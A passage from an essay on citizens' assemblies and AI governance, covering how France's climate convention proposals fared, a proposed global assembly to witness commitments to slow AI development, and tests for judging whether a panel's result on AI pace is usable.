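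A count of adopted recommendations can overstate a panel's influence. If a company had already planned 12 of a panel's 20 recommendations, it can change nothing and still announce that it adopted 60% of them. The useful figure is how many of the other eight it adopted. Outsiders can work out that number only if the company records its plans before the panel meets.

France's climate convention is the best-known case. President Macron promised to act on its proposals "without filter", by putting them to a referendum, sending them to parliament or enacting them directly as regulations. In June 2020 he received 149 proposals, rejected three straight away and accepted the rest. The government and parliament then weakened or dropped many of those he had accepted.

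| What members proposed | What happened |
|---|---|
| A 110 km/h speed limit on motorways | Macron rejected it |
| A 4% levy on large dividends | Macron rejected it |
| Putting protection of the environment above other rights in the constitution's preamble | Macron rejected it |
| An end to domestic flights where a train takes less than four hours | The law set the limit at two and a half hours |
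| A referendum on making ecocide a crime | No referendum; parliament created a lesser offence |
| A referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution's first article | The two houses of parliament couldn't agree on a text, and the government gave up |

Macron's three refusals were arguably the most defensible part of his response. He announced them openly, and at least two had been among the members' less popular proposals. Later changes did more damage because they altered proposals he had already accepted. When members met again in early 2021 to judge the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

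People disagree about how many of the convention's proposals were adopted. Carbone 4 counted 18 adopted unchanged, or 12%. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of government by lottery, puts the share implemented at more than 60%. The gap probably depends largely on whether altered proposals count as adopted, such as a four-hour rule that became a two-and-a-half-hour one. A sponsor could prevent such arguments by publishing the original wording of each recommendation beside the action it took in response.

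Governments have some excuse for choosing among a convention's recommendations, because elected politicians, unlike convention members, have to answer for the results. French voters could vote Macron out at the next election, but the users of an AI model have no similar way to remove the head of the company that makes it.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

For several years, Landemore has argued for a worldwide assembly. She proposed an early version with Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). In September 2026, she and Tang applied the idea to the pace of technological change, days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for that pace to slow.

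Landemore and Tang start from the fact that these companies can't simply agree to slow down, because American companies race each other and the United States races China. The two races are connected, since "if we slow down, China wins" is the main argument against binding rules at home. Landemore and Tang think such a race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people see it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter prefers the stag and settles for a hare only after losing faith in the others.

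The difference is easier to see with numbers. In this invented example, the table gives the value of each outcome to one country.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 3 | 2 |

If the chance that the rival holds back is p, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so holding back is better when p is above two-thirds. Each country can therefore choose to hold back without a world government forcing it, as long as it is confident enough that the other will too.

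If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from holding back for every probability p. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and a country would race even if it were certain its rival would hold back.

Landemore and Tang argue that confidence requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Verification has begun, since Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the limits that the evaluators judge them against, so the evaluators can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

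The stag-hunt premise is the most vulnerable part of this argument. In September, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Someone who believes that thinks racing alone is the best outcome. Landemore and Tang reply in effect that a lead is worth little if it ends in a disaster that ruins the leader too, but this depends on how likely disaster is, which experts disagree about. Evidence of danger might change a government's mind even if a witness could not.

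Public pressure could change US policy, but the administration has rejected a slowdown even though most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. A global assembly might carry more weight than a poll, but Washington could easily dismiss its findings as foreign advice. If organisers drew 100 members in proportion to the world's population, about four would be American and 17 Chinese. Choosing more Americans would make the assembly less representative of humanity.

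It is also unclear what the members could witness, since they can't inspect a training run and would have to rely on the evaluators. Specialists also don't yet agree on how to measure pace. Members could sensibly judge whether the evaluators are independent and have enough access, which resembles the retrospective review of institutions that Xiyue considers a natural task for assemblies. Their judgment would help a rival government that doubts the evaluators' honesty, but not one that doubts their competence. Any such government would first need to believe that nobody had interfered with the members, which would be hard to establish if they live under an authoritarian government.

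The problem gets harder with more companies. If each of five rivals is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is only 59%, below the two-thirds threshold in the example. To reach that threshold, a witness would have to make each rival about 92% likely to hold back.

One lesson the Carnegie Endowment (2023) draws from the 2021 global citizens' assembly on climate change is that institutions won't implement citizens' proposals without outside pressure, so organisers need allies in government, the media and social movements. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* goes further. It argues that research on AI and democracy relies too heavily on lotteries and deliberation, and should study the lasting publics through which people act together. On that view, a trade union or a protest movement may do more to slow AI than a well-informed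 assembly without outside support.

Landemore's August essay suggests that countries could be encouraged to join a global process if refusing meant losing access to joint safety research or to favourable arrangements for buying chips. She compares the authority of the final document to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which has gained weight over decades. That seems a fair model for general principles, but it is a poor fit for a race in which companies release new models every few months, and she concedes that there may not be time for a full assembly. She would therefore start with an online consultation, the quickest but least deliberative stage, to produce a draft within months. She would then add live discussion between participants and leave the assemblies until last.

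### Calls for national and standing assemblies

National assemblies would be easier to arrange. An Irish parliamentary committee on AI made 85 recommendations in its first interim report, including a citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. Ireland has held several assemblies on other subjects, so it has people who know how to run one.

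A University of Edinburgh report goes further, recommending that the UK government set up a properly resourced, standing citizens' assembly on AI and society with a continuing role in decisions. The recommendations came from a one-day event with 99 participants from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public. Because this was a meeting of interested parties, it is weak evidence of what a random group of Scots would ask for. Internationally, Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants community assemblies and global deliberation to be central to AI governance.

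DemocracyNext's *The European Citizens’ Assembly* argues that only a permanent assembly prevents sponsors from choosing when and how to convene citizens. This matters for questions about pace, because a company or minister could otherwise wait for good news about AI before asking the public how fast it should go. The proposed assembly would replace its members every few months, but the staff who organise it and choose its experts would stay, and could gain a lot of influence.

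### Tests for a usable result

People have begun to judge public input systematically. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), for example, sets out a framework of "democracy levels" partly to help people evaluate public input projects. The tests below cover the main weaknesses a single result about pace can have.

| Test | What would pass | How to treat a result that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent remit | Somebody with no stake in the answer sets or approves the question, and members can reject its premise | As an answer to the sponsor's question only |
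| Checked sample | The members' initial views on pace match a good survey of the people the decision would affect | As the views of the people who took part |
| Published data | Outsiders can see the briefing, both sets of answers, the control group's answers and how people with each initial view ended up | As the sponsor's own account |
| Repeated findings | Separate panels with different experts and briefings reach similar conclusions | As a finding that somebody should try to repeat |
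| Duty to respond | The sponsor records its plans in advance and promises a public reply to every recommendation | As advice that the sponsor can't cite in its own support |
| Route for revision | The sponsor names a date for a new panel and the events that would bring it forward | As out of date once the facts change |

The number of these tests a result needs to pass depends on how it will be used. A company that wants to change a chatbot's default settings could act on a single panel with published data, since users can change the settings back. A government that wants to slow an industry for years should expect to need a result that passes all six. It should still put the decision to its elected legislature, because even a panel that passed every test would not have given Grace a vote.

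Sponsors are most likely to skip the test of repetition because it multiplies the cost, but it is the best protection against an unlucky sample or a slanted briefing. If deliberation had no effect, each panel would be as likely to move towards a slowdown as away from one. Two panels would then both move towards it by chance a quarter of the time, and five panels would all do so only about 3% of the time. The panels need different briefings and experts, or they may all repeat the same mistake. Five panels of 100 people would often be more informative than one panel of 500.

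Revision matters more for pace than for most subjects, because a recommendation to go slower or faster is relative to a current speed that may change. A panel might accept the current rate of development provided that independent testers can keep up with it. If the testers fall behind six months later, the panel's reason for accepting that rate no longer holds, and the sponsor should ask again instead of relying on the old answer. Sponsors can prepare for this by asking members to name such conditions before the panel ends.
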